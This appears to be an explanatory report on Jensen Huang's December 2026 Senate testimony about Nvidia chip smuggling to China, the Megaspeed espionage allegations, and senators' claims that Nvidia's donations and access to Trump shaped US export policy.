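# Senators' questions about Jensen Huang's ties to Donald Trump at the December 2026 export-control hearing

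## The hearing of 3 December 2026 and what led to it

On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the American chip company Nvidia, testified before the US Senate Banking Committee about how Nvidia's artificial intelligence chips have reached China in spite of US law. He had resigned three weeks earlier, after reports of an affair with a Chinese businesswoman whom US officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence, and got his job back eleven days later with help from President Donald Trump. Senators of both parties asked him about the chips, the woman and Trump, whose administration had loosened the rules on selling Nvidia's chips to China while the two men were growing close.

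### The chips and the rules on exporting them

Nvidia, which Huang co-founded in 1993, designs graphics processing units. These chips do many calculations at once, and before the AI boom most of them went into machines for video games. AI needs the same kind of arithmetic on a far larger scale. A developer trains a model by running huge amounts of data through thousands of chips, then needs more chips to run the model for its users. Nvidia sells its chips to computer makers, who build them into servers and sell those to cloud companies and data centres. Much of what Huang later told senators about smuggling concerned this chain of buyers.

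The case for keeping the best chips out of China rests on the fact that Chinese firms cannot yet make enough advanced chips themselves. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank, told a House committee in January that this shortage was the main thing stopping China from overtaking the United States in AI. Helen Toner of Georgetown University had made a similar argument to House members in May 2025. She called access to advanced chips the "biggest advantage" the US had, but added that officials had applied and enforced the rules imperfectly (Export Compliance Daily, *Lawmakers Hear Mixed Feedback on How Best to Protect AI Tech Lead*, 2025). The chips also raise a military concern because armies can use them too.

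Huang has long argued that limits on Nvidia's China sales hurt American companies without slowing Chinese AI, according to TNW's *Jensen Huang won’t testify before the Senate on Nvidia’s China chip sales*. In December 2025 Huang, whose company would sell the chips, told reporters, "We should offer the most competitive chips we can to the Chinese market."

Export controls are US rules that forbid companies to send certain goods, including advanced AI chips, to certain countries or buyers without government permission, called an export licence. Companies apply for a licence before a controlled sale so that officials can review the buyer before anything ships. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. When Estevez headed the bureau, he told the same Senate committee in *Statement of Alan F. Estevez* (2022) that BIS's mission was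 to serve national security, foreign policy and economic goals and to promote American leadership in technology. Those aims can conflict. A chip sale to China may help an American company stay ahead of its rivals but also help a Chinese laboratory, and somebody has to decide which matters more.

Chinese companies can still get access to the chips despite the rules. One way is diversion, in which a firm in Singapore or Malaysia buys chips in what looks like a lawful sale and passes them on to a forbidden buyer. Another is for a Chinese developer to rent time over the internet on chips that stay in Singapore. A rule about shipping goods does not easily cover such rentals, because no chip crosses a border.

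The Senate Banking Committee oversees export controls as well as banking and housing. Its list of subcommittee duties groups export controls with trade promotion and export financing, and includes BIS under its old name, the Bureau of Export Administration. Under the Export Control Reform Act, the Commerce Department must hand over information it has gathered under the export rules when the committee's chairman or ranking minority member asks for it, as the Senate Banking Committee (2026) explained when it published a July letter on chip licensing. The ranking member is the most senior senator from the committee's minority party, so a Democrat in that position can demand licensing records from a Republican administration without any Republican votes.

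### From the June invitation to the December interviews

That Democrat is Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts. In a letter of 4 June 2026, Warren (2026) invited Huang to a public hearing a week later to speak about the export rules and Nvidia's business in China. He would have had five minutes for an opening statement before taking questions. The letter was not a subpoena, so he was free to refuse, and he did. He offered instead to receive Warren or any other committee member at Nvidia's headquarters in Santa Clara.

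The hearing of 11 June went ahead without Huang. One witness, David Feith, a former National Security Council official, devoted his remarks to AI competition with China and the importance of export controls, as he said at the start of his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (Feith, 2026). Warren talked about Huang's dealings with Trump, in remarks that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published the same day. Her questions about Trump came more than four months before the press reported anything about a spy, so the scandal did not prompt them.

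Megaspeed, the company at the centre of that scandal, is a Singapore-based data-centre business that rents out computing power on Nvidia chips. It became an official Nvidia partner in 2023 and bought more than $4.8 billion worth of chips, according to *What we know about the mystery woman* (Scribner, 2026). US officials had been looking into the company since 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Also in 2025, Bloomberg reported that Singapore was investigating whether Megaspeed had smuggled chips to China. Megaspeed responded in December 2025 that the reporting contained "misleading information and incorrect insinuations", according to *Who is Alice Huang, the Chinese exec accused of spying on Nvidia* (The Straits Times, 2026).

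A New York Times report of 29 October 2026 turned a trade-enforcement matter into a national story. Citing unnamed sources, the newspaper reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, an executive linked to Megaspeed, was passing information to Beijing, and that Jensen Huang was her target. It also reported the suspicion that Megaspeed was steering Nvidia chips to China. AFP's *AI and spies* (2026) describes what followed. Nvidia's board opened an investigation after Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair, and on 9 November the company's shares fell by as much as 8% during trading, wiping out around $300 billion in market value. He resigned on 12 November, and Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, took over temporarily.

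Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, is a Chinese citizen and is not related to Jensen Huang. Corporate documents cited by Scribner show that she became Megaspeed's managing director in March 2023, when the company, previously the Singapore arm of a Chinese video-game developer, took its present name. She resigned soon after another firm bought Megaspeed in November 2023, but employees told the Wall Street Journal that she kept running the business. In mid-November 2026, *Megaspeed* (Viviani, 2026) reported a statement from the company that she had not worked there for over a year.

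Jensen Huang said the affair lasted from late 2024 until late 2025 or early 2026, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. If his account is right and Nvidia cut Megaspeed off in June 2025, it did so during the affair.

The claim that she was a spy rests on the reported conclusions of intelligence officials, which the public cannot check. The Chinese government denies it, and a foreign ministry spokesman called it "groundless" and a smear, according to China's state news agency (*China rejects spy allegation linked to Nvidia CEO*, Xinhua, 2026). Jensen Huang does not believe it either, and he says he never gave her sensitive information. Nvidia's board has found no reason to think she obtained trade secrets. Shum, a businessman who worked in China for more than two decades, noted early on in *Alice Huang* (2026) that nobody had published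 the underlying evidence or proved an espionage case in court. He guessed from her business career that she was mainly a commercial fixer, but he had no inside knowledge of the intelligence.

Part of the allegation directly concerns export policy. The New York Times reported that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited her partly to influence how Jensen Huang felt about selling AI chips to Chinese firms. No public evidence shows that she influenced his views on this, let alone the US government's rules.

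Congress moved quickly after Huang resigned as chief executive. On 18 November, Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, announced that Huang and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had agreed to appear (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘We want to know why’*). On 23 November the board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang, citing information from the US government that left it confident he posed no security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*). He would therefore appear before the senators as the sitting chief executive.

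On 1 December, members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House Select Committee on China held a closed-door, transcribed interview with Huang that ran for more than 11 hours. On 2 December, the day before Huang appeared in the Senate, they questioned Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel. *Highlights From Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before Congress* (Wang, 2026) reports that a committee summary found that the two men appeared to contradict each other on several issues. The House has not released either transcript, so outsiders cannot tell whether one of them was untruthful, or whether they remembered things differently or had known different things.

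### The hearing

The committee called the hearing "Protecting America's AI Advantage: Oversight of US Export Controls". Scott chaired it, and Warren was the ranking member. Both made opening statements, Huang gave his under oath, and the senators then questioned him in turn. The hearing lasted three hours according to PBS News, in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026), and nearly four according to CBS News.

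Scott's opening was harsh for a chairman of the president's own party. He said national security "was jeopardized" and still was, and that the committee would find out who had known what and when. He raised both diversion and the remote renting of chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and he ordered Nvidia to preserve all relevant records. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Warren as saying, "The main questions here are not about who Mr. Huang slept with." She wanted to know how he had made money by, in her view, putting national security at risk, and why the government had let him.

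In his opening remarks, Huang admitted that he had been slow to understand Nvidia's geopolitical role. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him as saying that he "did not see clearly enough until recently Nvidia's place in geopolitics" after thirty years spent on engineering and building the company. Several senators found that hard to believe of a man who ran the world's largest chipmaker.

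When Scott asked about smuggling, Huang answered that, regretfully, he now believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He had never said so publicly. Huang and Nvidia had long maintained that the company's most advanced chips were not being diverted to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

Huang acknowledged that Nvidia chips had been smuggled, but he did not concede that Nvidia had broken the law or knowingly sold to a smuggler. In his prepared statement, he said Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed" was diverting them or would do so. That claim covers only what the company believed, so it could be true even if a great many chips were diverted. He said the smuggling occurred far down the chain of buyers, with "our customers' customers' customer", AP reported in *Jensen Huang acknowledges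 Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He also told senators that Nvidia had developed a technology, Fleet Intelligence, that helps locate its chips and detect smuggling.

Huang was even more guarded about Megaspeed. He said Nvidia had found no proof that the company smuggled chips, but was now investigating whether it or its affiliates had. He explained that computers often sit in their boxes at a data centre for weeks or months before anyone sets them up, and that Nvidia's staff had gone to inspect some. After a while, he said, they came to feel that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Teter then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list.

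Warren charged that Huang's earlier assurances about diversion had misled investors and the public. "It was not a lie," Huang replied, and he repeated his belief that Megaspeed had not diverted chips. Megaspeed's reluctance to open the boxes makes that belief harder to defend. The reluctance doesn't prove smuggling, but Nvidia thought it serious enough to give up one of its larger buyers in the region.

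After the questions ended, the committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, in case he failed to appear as promised on 17 December.

Senators repeatedly brought up Trump at the hearing, although its title did not mention him. According to ABC News' *Timeline of the stunning fall of powerful Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), he and Huang first met at the White House on 31 January 2025. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, an older but still powerful AI chip, in return for a 25% cut for the US government. The order of these events does not by itself show that the relationship influenced the decision. It is much harder to establish whether the relationship changed what the United States allowed Nvidia to sell to China than to establish what the relationship consisted of, because Trump might have approved the sales anyway.

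## The Democratic senators' case that donations and access bought favourable policy

Democrats on the committee thought Nvidia had won favourable decisions from the Trump administration, including permission to sell more chips to China, because it had given money to projects the president cared about and Huang talked to him directly. Warren made this charge in her opening statement, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland put it to Huang in person.

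### Warren's opening statement

In the first part of her statement, Warren accused Huang of lying about where Nvidia's chips ended up, which he later denied. She then said the administration had the tools to keep the chips out of China and asked, "so why didn't they?"

She answered by asking whether the difference had been made by Huang's $1 million for the inauguration, the "million more" she said he had paid to dine with Trump at Mar-a-Lago, the president's Florida club, or the $25 million Nvidia had pledged towards the ballroom Trump is adding to the White House. *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026), a newsletter's transcript of the main exchanges, includes these questions.

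Warren said that, whatever the reason, Huang "sure got what he wanted". She cited a ride to China on Air Force One, a seat at the table for Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, and his job back after Trump "personally intervened with the Nvidia board". She added that Trump and Lutnick's family apparently owned Nvidia stock. She called it "a huge national security scandal and a huge corruption scandal".

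The benefits on that list went to Huang himself, and none of them is an export rule. A seat on Air Force One gives an executive prestige and some hours near the president, but not permission to export chips. The China trip took place in May 2026, according to *Nvidia's $25 million ballroom gift and chips in China* (LaForge, 2026), five months after Trump approved the H200. The trip is therefore evidence that the two men were close, but it can't help explain the approval.

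Two of Warren's other complaints concerned policy. She said the Commerce Department had cleared Nvidia's exports and reportedly muzzled investigators who were looking into Megaspeed. Lutnick has called a similar CBS News report "fake news". She also said Huang had lobbied hard, and successfully, against chip restrictions in the previous year's National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence policy law.

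The National (2025) reported in December that Huang had met members of the Banking Committee and pushed them to drop a provision that would have made it harder to sell chips to China. Warren complained about the closed-door meeting and said he should testify "publicly and under oath". Huang met Trump separately the same day, 3 December, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators* (Brown, 2025). But Congress writes the defence bill, so Huang may have persuaded enough lawmakers himself, in which case the provision's defeat wasn't a favour from Trump.

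### Van Hollen's questions

Van Hollen alleged corruption before the hearing. When the board reinstated Huang on 23 November, the senator linked Huang's return to the ballroom gift and Trump's trades in Nvidia stock, according to YAC News' *Senators challenge Trump's Nvidia intervention over Huang* (2026). On 29 November he told CBS that it was a "case of corruption in the Trump administration", LaForge reported.

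The senator opened his questioning at the hearing by saying that Huang had attended a fundraising dinner at Mar-a-Lago that "reportedly cost $1 million per plate" and that Nvidia had donated $25 million to the ballroom. He asked whether Huang denied any of this. Huang responded only about the dinner. According to Decoding Fox News's transcript, he said he had been in Florida to receive an Edison award and was invited "because he heard I was in Florida". He added, "I did not pay $1 million for dinner, sir."

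Van Hollen then asked whether Nvidia had contributed $1 million to the inaugural fund. "I believe we did," Huang said, and he repeated that he had not paid $1 million for dinner.

The senator concluded that it was Trump "who came to your rescue" when Huang's actions over Megaspeed contributed to Huang losing his job. He said the case centred on a "cozy, back scratching relationship" with the president that had "compromised the national security of the American people". He then moved straight on to Alice Huang, without asking Jensen Huang to respond or asking whether any payment had affected any decision.

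Most of Van Hollen's remaining questions were about how Megaspeed had obtained so many chips. The Information had reported that Alice Huang told colleagues and customers she could always get Nvidia chips because she was close to people at the company. Jensen Huang called this boasting and "just not true". Van Hollen reminded him that in October he had described their dealings as normal. Jensen Huang acknowledged the sexual relationship but said his business team had managed the account throughout.

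Van Hollen pointed out that she had been able to phone Nvidia's chief executive while the authorities in Singapore were holding her. Huang said she had wanted to know why they were still holding her after she had answered all their questions. Van Hollen also asked why Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed at all when American companies were clamouring for the same chips. Huang replied that America was a large part of the world's computing market but not all of it.

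Van Hollen's evidence about security had little connection to his evidence about Trump. He spent most of his time arguing that Megaspeed got its chips because Alice Huang was close to Jensen Huang. That argument does not involve Trump, and Van Hollen himself dated Megaspeed's rise to 2023, when Joe Biden was president.

Raphael Warnock of Georgia also raised the ballroom, telling Huang that Trump "helps out his billionaire benefactors". After the hearing, on 7 December, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut wrote to Huang that the events around the ballroom donation bore "every hallmark of a pay-to-play scheme", according to The Straits Times' *US senator blasts Nvidia donation for Trump ballroom as ‘pay-to-play scheme’* (2026). Nvidia did not immediately respond to a request for comment on his letter.

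### What Nvidia paid, and who asked for it

Huang did not dispute the inaugural gift. Warren described it as his own donation, but Van Hollen asked about Nvidia, and Huang's use of "we" suggests that the company made it. Neither senator established when Nvidia paid or whether anybody had asked it to.

The evidence about the dinner is less clear. Warren spoke as if Huang had paid a million dollars to attend, but she named no source for the payment when she listed it. Huang admitted attending but denied under oath that he had paid a million dollars to do so. The figure comes from a press report of the dinner's price per head, which doesn't show what any particular guest paid.

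But Huang's denial was narrow. Van Hollen didn't ask whether Nvidia or somebody else had paid for his seat, or whether Huang had paid a smaller sum, and neither senator offered evidence of any such payment. If Huang's account is complete, he ate as Trump's guest, and the dinner is evidence of access but not of payment.

The dinner may still have mattered. Huang began arguing there against planned restrictions on the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market, according to *Sex-Mad CEO Cornered Over Mar-a-Lago Dinner With Trump* (Tomazin, 2026). The chance to make that case to the president in person was valuable regardless of who paid for the meal.

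By far the largest payment was for the ballroom, a $300 million addition that private donors are funding on the site of the White House's East Wing. Huang acknowledged in October 2025 that Nvidia was one of the donors but did not give a figure. He told reporters that he was "delighted to help contribute in a small way" to a national monument, according to NOTUS's *Nvidia CEO Confirms He’s Helping to Fund Trump’s Ballroom*.

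The public learned the figure a year later, on 15 October 2026, when the Washington Post reported that Nvidia and Apple had each committed $25 million (Reuters, *Nvidia, Apple each gave $25 million for Trump’s ballroom, Washington Post reports*, 2026). The newspaper had obtained a confidential list of donors (Stanciuc, *Nvidia and Apple each gave $25M to Trump’s ballroom, Washington Post says*, 2026). The list covered 67 donations worth $333 million, and Nvidia's share was about 7.5%. Huang confirmed the sum at the Senate hearing and told Warnock that the money was "not for President Trump's ballroom, for United States ballroom".

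*Nvidia Sought Secrecy for $25 Million Trump Ballroom Donation, Records Show* (The Intellectualist, 2026) describes fundraising records, obtained by the Post, which show that Nvidia had asked for anonymity. When the White House published the names of 37 donors in November 2025, Nvidia's was missing. The request looks bad, but it does not fit well with a plan to hide the donation, because Huang had talked about it cheerfully in front of reporters, although its size stayed hidden.

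Citing records, Blumenthal said in his letter that Nvidia committed $5 million on 7 October 2025 and decided around 1 November to pay another $20 million. If he is right, Nvidia had promised only $5 million when Huang spoke on 28 October of contributing "in a small way", and it raised its commitment to $25 million within days.

The timing of the increase helps the Democrats' case. On 31 October, about a day before the date Blumenthal gives for it, Huang told reporters that Trump would decide whether Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, in China. The second payment also shortens the gap between the gift and the H200 approval to five weeks. Novaknown's *Nvidia Paid $25M for Trump's Ballroom* (2026), published the day before Blumenthal's letter, dated the whole commitment to October and put the gap at two months.

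The best evidence on who asked for the money is Huang's sworn interview with House members on 1 December. The House released the transcript the day after he faced the Senate. Huang acknowledged that the White House had solicited Nvidia's support. *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him as saying of Trump, "I don't know who did, but it wasn't him." Huang said that, to his knowledge, it wasn't Lutnick either.

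Huang said that someone at the White House had called someone on his team. The caller did not name a specific amount but "presented options of what other people have done", and the company's board chose to give $25 million, according to Raw Story's *'Do you have a memory disorder?'* (2026). Novaknown reports that $25 million was the top tier and quotes Huang as saying it "didn't occur to me to say that it wasn't appropriate".

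His account describes one choice from a menu, while Blumenthal's records point to two commitments more than three weeks apart. Both could be accurate if the board chose a lower amount first and raised it later, but something would have prompted the increase. Blumenthal has asked Nvidia how it arrived at each amount, and whether Trump or anyone else suggested the extra $20 million. Blumenthal has also warned donors that they may face subpoenas from January, when he takes over an investigative subcommittee.

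NBC News, citing one unnamed source, reported that the gift was solicited by Meredith O'Rourke, a longtime Trump fundraiser who works outside government. Novaknown notes that the White House's pledge form for the ballroom listed O'Rourke as the main contact, and argues that a request from her amounts to a request from the White House. That seems a fair description of how a company would have understood it. Still, an official who asks for money while the government is weighing the donor's case has a more direct conflict of interest than an outside fundraiser does, and nobody has shown publicly that an official solicited this gift. A spokesperson for Trump and O'Rourke responded, "He can't be bought," when Warren and other Democrats wrote about the ballroom donors in November.

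House Democrats gave differing accounts of the interview before the transcript came out. Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had revealed that the administration sought the donation, according to The Asian Age's *US Lawmaker* (2026). Novaknown reports that Meeks said Trump himself had solicited it, which Huang's testimony contradicts. Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the China committee, correctly attributed the request to "someone from the White House, not the president".

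The Republicans who published the transcript showed less interest in the gift. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) highlights thirteen points, including Huang's failures of memory and his habit of deleting messages, but none of them is about the ballroom.

### The argument, step by step

The Democrats' case rests on four claims:

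1. Nvidia gave money to Trump's projects, and Huang had access to Trump.
2. The administration made decisions worth billions of dollars to Nvidia.
3. The money and the access caused those decisions.
4. American national security suffered as a result.

Huang's own testimony largely establishes the donations and the access. He confirmed the ballroom gift, said he believed Nvidia had made the inaugural one, and admitted going to the dinner. He told House investigators that Trump and Lutnick were his two main contacts in the administration. He said he had spoken with Trump a handful of times over a year, mostly by phone, before the Megaspeed story broke.

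He had been more open with reporters. In June 2026 he said that Trump "calls me in the middle of the night", according to *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump* (Boak, 2026). The strongest evidence of his access came from the House interview, in which Huang described bargaining with Trump in person over a term of his company's export permission, the government's share of revenue from H200 sales to China. Trump opened at 50%, Huang suggested 15%, and Trump settled on 25%.

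The public record also supports the claim that Nvidia received valuable decisions. Trump himself announced the H200 approval, which was potentially worth billions to the company. In May 2025, Huang had put the Chinese market at about $50 billion, though Nvidia's actual earnings depend on how many chips it sold there after the approval. The approval was not a formality, since The National had reported days earlier that some White House officials had raised national security concerns.

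At the hearing, neither Warren nor Van Hollen presented a document or a witness tying a payment to a decision. Warren asked whether there was a link, and Van Hollen said he believed there was one. The idea is not confined to Democrats. Semafor's *Nvidia CEO ‘proud and delighted’ to support Trump ballroom* (2025) stated in October 2025 that Huang's relationship with Trump had helped Nvidia win "some valuable policy victories". Huang says there was "no relationship" between the gift and the approval. He told Meeks the same when Meeks pressed him on how close together the two events came, according to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026).

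The Democrats' charge can have force without proof of a spoken bargain. According to Huang, the White House asked Nvidia for money while the president was deciding what Nvidia could sell in China. A company in that position might give because it hopes for a favour or fears the consequences of refusing. A president might then favour the company without anybody mentioning chips. That would be improper influence even without a deal, and it would leave very little evidence.

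Some facts weaken this case. Apple gave the same amount, so the size of the donation alone doesn't show that Nvidia was buying chip policy. Trump also drove a hard bargain with Nvidia. At a 25% share, the government would collect $250 million on the first $1 billion of H200 sales, ten times Nvidia's $25 million gift to the ballroom. However, that money would go to the Treasury, while the ballroom is Trump's own project, so he may not have valued the two sums equally. He had also just agreed a trade truce with Xi, which gave him another reason to relax the rules.

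Some of the most useful records that might settle the matter may not exist. Huang testified that he routinely deletes his messages and could not recall whether he had deleted any he exchanged with Trump or Lutnick. He also said that when Trump phoned, he generally went somewhere he could talk alone. The lack of a written trace is therefore only weak evidence against impropriety, and it is not evidence of it either. Nvidia's board and whoever made the call to Nvidia should know more about why the gift was $25 million, but the Senate has not yet questioned any of them in public.

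The hearing produced a good deal of evidence of harm to security, but most of it concerned smuggling, which Huang conceded was happening. Trump's December 2025 decision instead approved lawful sales of H200s. Whether lawful sales damage the United States is a policy question on which Warren and Huang disagree. Huang told the House that selling even Blackwell chips to China would be good for America.

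To connect the smuggling to the donations, Democrats would have to show that the donations led officials to treat Nvidia or its customers leniently. Warren cited the reports of muzzled investigators. Near the end of the hearing, she also asked Huang whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about chip smuggling. He answered, "Not that I recall," according to CBS News.

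## The answer from Huang, Nvidia and the White House

Huang tells the Democrats that he gives Trump the same advice about China that he gives in public, and that the government then decides for itself. The White House says its policy on advanced chips has been consistent, and the Justice Department says it has no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. On this account, Trump let Nvidia sell chips to China because he found the case for it convincing, and the donations made no difference.

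### Huang's account of his contacts with Trump and Lutnick

Huang described the relationship most fully in his sworn House interview of 1 December. When investigators asked whether he and Trump were close, he first wondered how to define that. "My relationship with President Trump is respectful," he then said, according to Mollman. He added, "Whenever he calls I'm at his service." He told the lawmakers he would be just as available to them, although in June he had turned down Warren's invitation to testify.

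Huang said he had met Lutnick, his other main contact in the administration, a handful of times over a year, about as often as he had spoken with Trump before the Megaspeed story broke. He rarely texted with Trump and never emailed him. Other Nvidia employees usually joined his in-person meetings with either man, but he generally took Trump's calls alone.

Boak reported that Huang told reporters in June that Trump phones him in the middle of the night, which might suggest more than a handful of conversations. The two accounts don't conflict, since a few of those calls could have come late. The number also matters less than it seems to, because Huang doesn't need to call often to influence Trump. When the two men bargained over H200 revenue, Huang got Trump to settle for half the share Trump had first demanded.

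Huang also spoke to Trump after the House requested his testimony and before the interview. He said they did not discuss that he was going to testify, NPR reported.

Investigators wanted to know whether anyone in China had been using Huang to reach the president. He acknowledged direct contact with senior Chinese officials, but denied that they had asked him to oppose tighter export controls or to lobby Trump for sales of the H200 or Blackwell. When Meeks asked whether Alice Huang had ever made such requests, he answered, "Absolutely not, sir." He also denied telling her about his conversations with Trump. He was less definite about whether she had ever been with him while he communicated with the president, answering, "Not that I recall, sir."

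Some of Huang's record supports his denials. In May 2023 he told the Financial Times that the chip controls risked enormous damage to American technology companies. That was before his sporadic contact with Alice Huang, which began in late 2023 by the account he gave the House. But his denials answer the espionage allegation much better than they answer Warren and Van Hollen. Nvidia stood to earn billions of dollars in China, so he had reason to ask for permission to sell there without any prompting from Beijing. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reported that he told House members the chance to "participate in China" was "a big gift" for Nvidia.

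### The argument for selling older chips to China

Huang argued for sales to China while Biden was president, and he has done so both publicly and privately. On 3 December 2025, exactly a year before the Senate hearing, he took part in a public conversation at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which published it as *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025). He met Trump the same day and discussed export controls with him.

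The argument starts with the software that developers use to write AI programs. Nvidia's tools, called CUDA, are designed for its own chips, and developers who switch to another make have to rewrite and retest a lot of code, so most don't switch. If Chinese developers can buy Nvidia chips, they keep writing for them, and the models they publish run well on the American chips that customers in other countries already own.

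Under a ban, those developers still want to build AI, so they buy from domestic makers such as Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Their purchases fund Huawei's next chip, and their complaints help it fix its software. After some years, Huawei has a product it can sell in Asia, Africa and the Middle East, and American policy has helped create a serious rival to Nvidia.

In his prepared testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang wrote that the United States is "best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". He added that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. The second principle is meant to make the first safe, on the reasoning that China can buy older chips without catching up if American laboratories always have newer ones. At the hearing, Huang said that older generations of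 American technology should be allowed to compete abroad if the government permitted it. Republican senator Katie Britt called this position "totally unacceptable".

Several people outside Nvidia have made similar arguments. Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that the idea was to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, while keeping the best ones back. His support is weak evidence for Huang's case, since he was one of the two officials Huang spoke to most. David Sacks, then advising the White House on AI, argued the same month that H20 sales would deny Huawei a huge home market from which to expand. Trump seems to have been drawn by the money. According to Huang, the president saw the H200 sales as an "opportunity for the United States".

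The technology analyst Ben Thompson reached a similar conclusion in 2025 for different reasons. In his newsletter, Stratechery, he argued that China should go on depending on chips from Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, because it would then have more to lose by attacking the island. He wanted Washington to restrict chipmaking machines instead of chips. His argument doesn't depend on Nvidia's profits or on what Huang told Trump, which shows that a president could have approved the sales for strategic reasons, though not that Trump did.

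### Why critics think the sales help a military rival

The main objection is that every chip sold to China, even an older one, adds to the computing power of a military rival. If an older chip does a quarter of the work of a new one, a buyer with enough money can make up much of the difference by buying four, though they use more electricity and are harder to connect.

Huang's argument holds only if American chips replace Chinese ones, so that each sale by Nvidia is one that Huawei loses. But Chinese factories cannot yet make enough advanced chips to meet demand. Until they can, Huawei can sell every chip it produces, and an Nvidia chip mostly adds to China's total. Nvidia may still keep developers used to its software, but in exchange the United States accepts a larger Chinese supply of computing power.

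The critics include people who worked for Trump. Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2026 on behalf of FDD. Pottinger (2026) warned in *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* that "a few myths" had begun to steer American policymakers towards losing the competition with China.

John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, also objected to the H200 decision. In a letter published by the committee, he wrote that Trump's own export controls had been "highly effective" and had driven China to "increasingly desperate illicit procurement". He argued that selling cutting-edge chips to Chinese companies risked throwing away the advantage Trump had won in his first term. The committee asked the Commerce Department for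 a briefing on the analysis behind the decision.

Moolenaar's point about smuggling is awkward for Huang. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'* reported in May 2026 that Huang said China had enough chips despite the American bans. According to Geopolitechs (2025), he told Chinese state television in July 2025 that China's AI would keep advancing without Nvidia. Yet he now accepts that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into the country. Smugglers take that risk because buyers there will pay for the chips, which suggests that Chinese chips are not yet a full substitute.

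In July 2026 the White House's top science official said that Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, had trained its fast-improving Kimi model on the output of Anthropic's technology, probably using Nvidia chips. Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026) reported the accusation. If it is true, Nvidia's chips helped a Chinese company compete with the American laboratories that Huang wants to keep ahead. Even then, the H200 approval may not be to blame, because Moonshot could have got its chips in other ways.

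Huang's argument also depends on China's government letting Nvidia sell its chips there, which it may not do. After the White House loosened the rules on the H20 in August 2025, The National reported that China had blocked imports of the chip while it investigated alleged "backdoor features". Nvidia denied that its chips had any. If Beijing wants Huawei to have the home market, it can keep Nvidia out whatever Washington allows, and the ban that Huang blames for helping Huawei becomes less important.

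Huang has said that the Chinese will not accept degraded chips, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans*. This is a problem for a policy of selling only older products, because a chip good enough to win customers from Huawei is also useful to a Chinese laboratory or army. Huang has also defended selling newer chips, telling the House that selling Blackwells to China would be good for America.

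Huang has given two kinds of answer about the military danger. Butts reported in *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang brushes off US fears* that Huang played it down in a 2025 CNN interview, arguing that China's armed forces would not rely on American technology that Washington could cut off at any time. In the House interview, Huang said he did not know that the Chinese military had used Nvidia chips. He repeatedly said that he was unfamiliar with the military uses of his technology and would defer to the government on them, according to *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republicans.

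Deferring to the government is reasonable for a company, but it is more awkward for Huang, because the president consults him about what the government should do. Huang knows more than almost anybody about the market for AI chips and how developers choose them. By his own account he knows little about the military risk, which is the other half of the decision, so Trump needed to hear about that from somebody else.

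Nvidia's promise to follow the rules raises a similar problem. Huang wrote in his Senate statement that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to comply fully, and he accepts the need for strong licensing rules. He also told House members that he would sell chips to a company involved in a genocide if the sale were legal, according to the summary in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). The chairmen took this as a lack of concern for human rights. Huang might answer that companies shouldn't run their own foreign policy. But if Nvidia will make any legal sale, only the law keeps its chips from dangerous buyers, and Huang was advising the president on what the law should allow.

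### What the White House, Trump and the Justice Department said

Nvidia said in a statement after the hearing that Huang had "made clear NVIDIA's compliance with export control laws" and described new safeguards. White House spokesman Matthew Middleton defended the administration's record, telling Newsweek, "This Administration has been very consistent" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He said the country's best chips had to be kept for "U.S. SI innovators, not Chinese shell companies". "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI.

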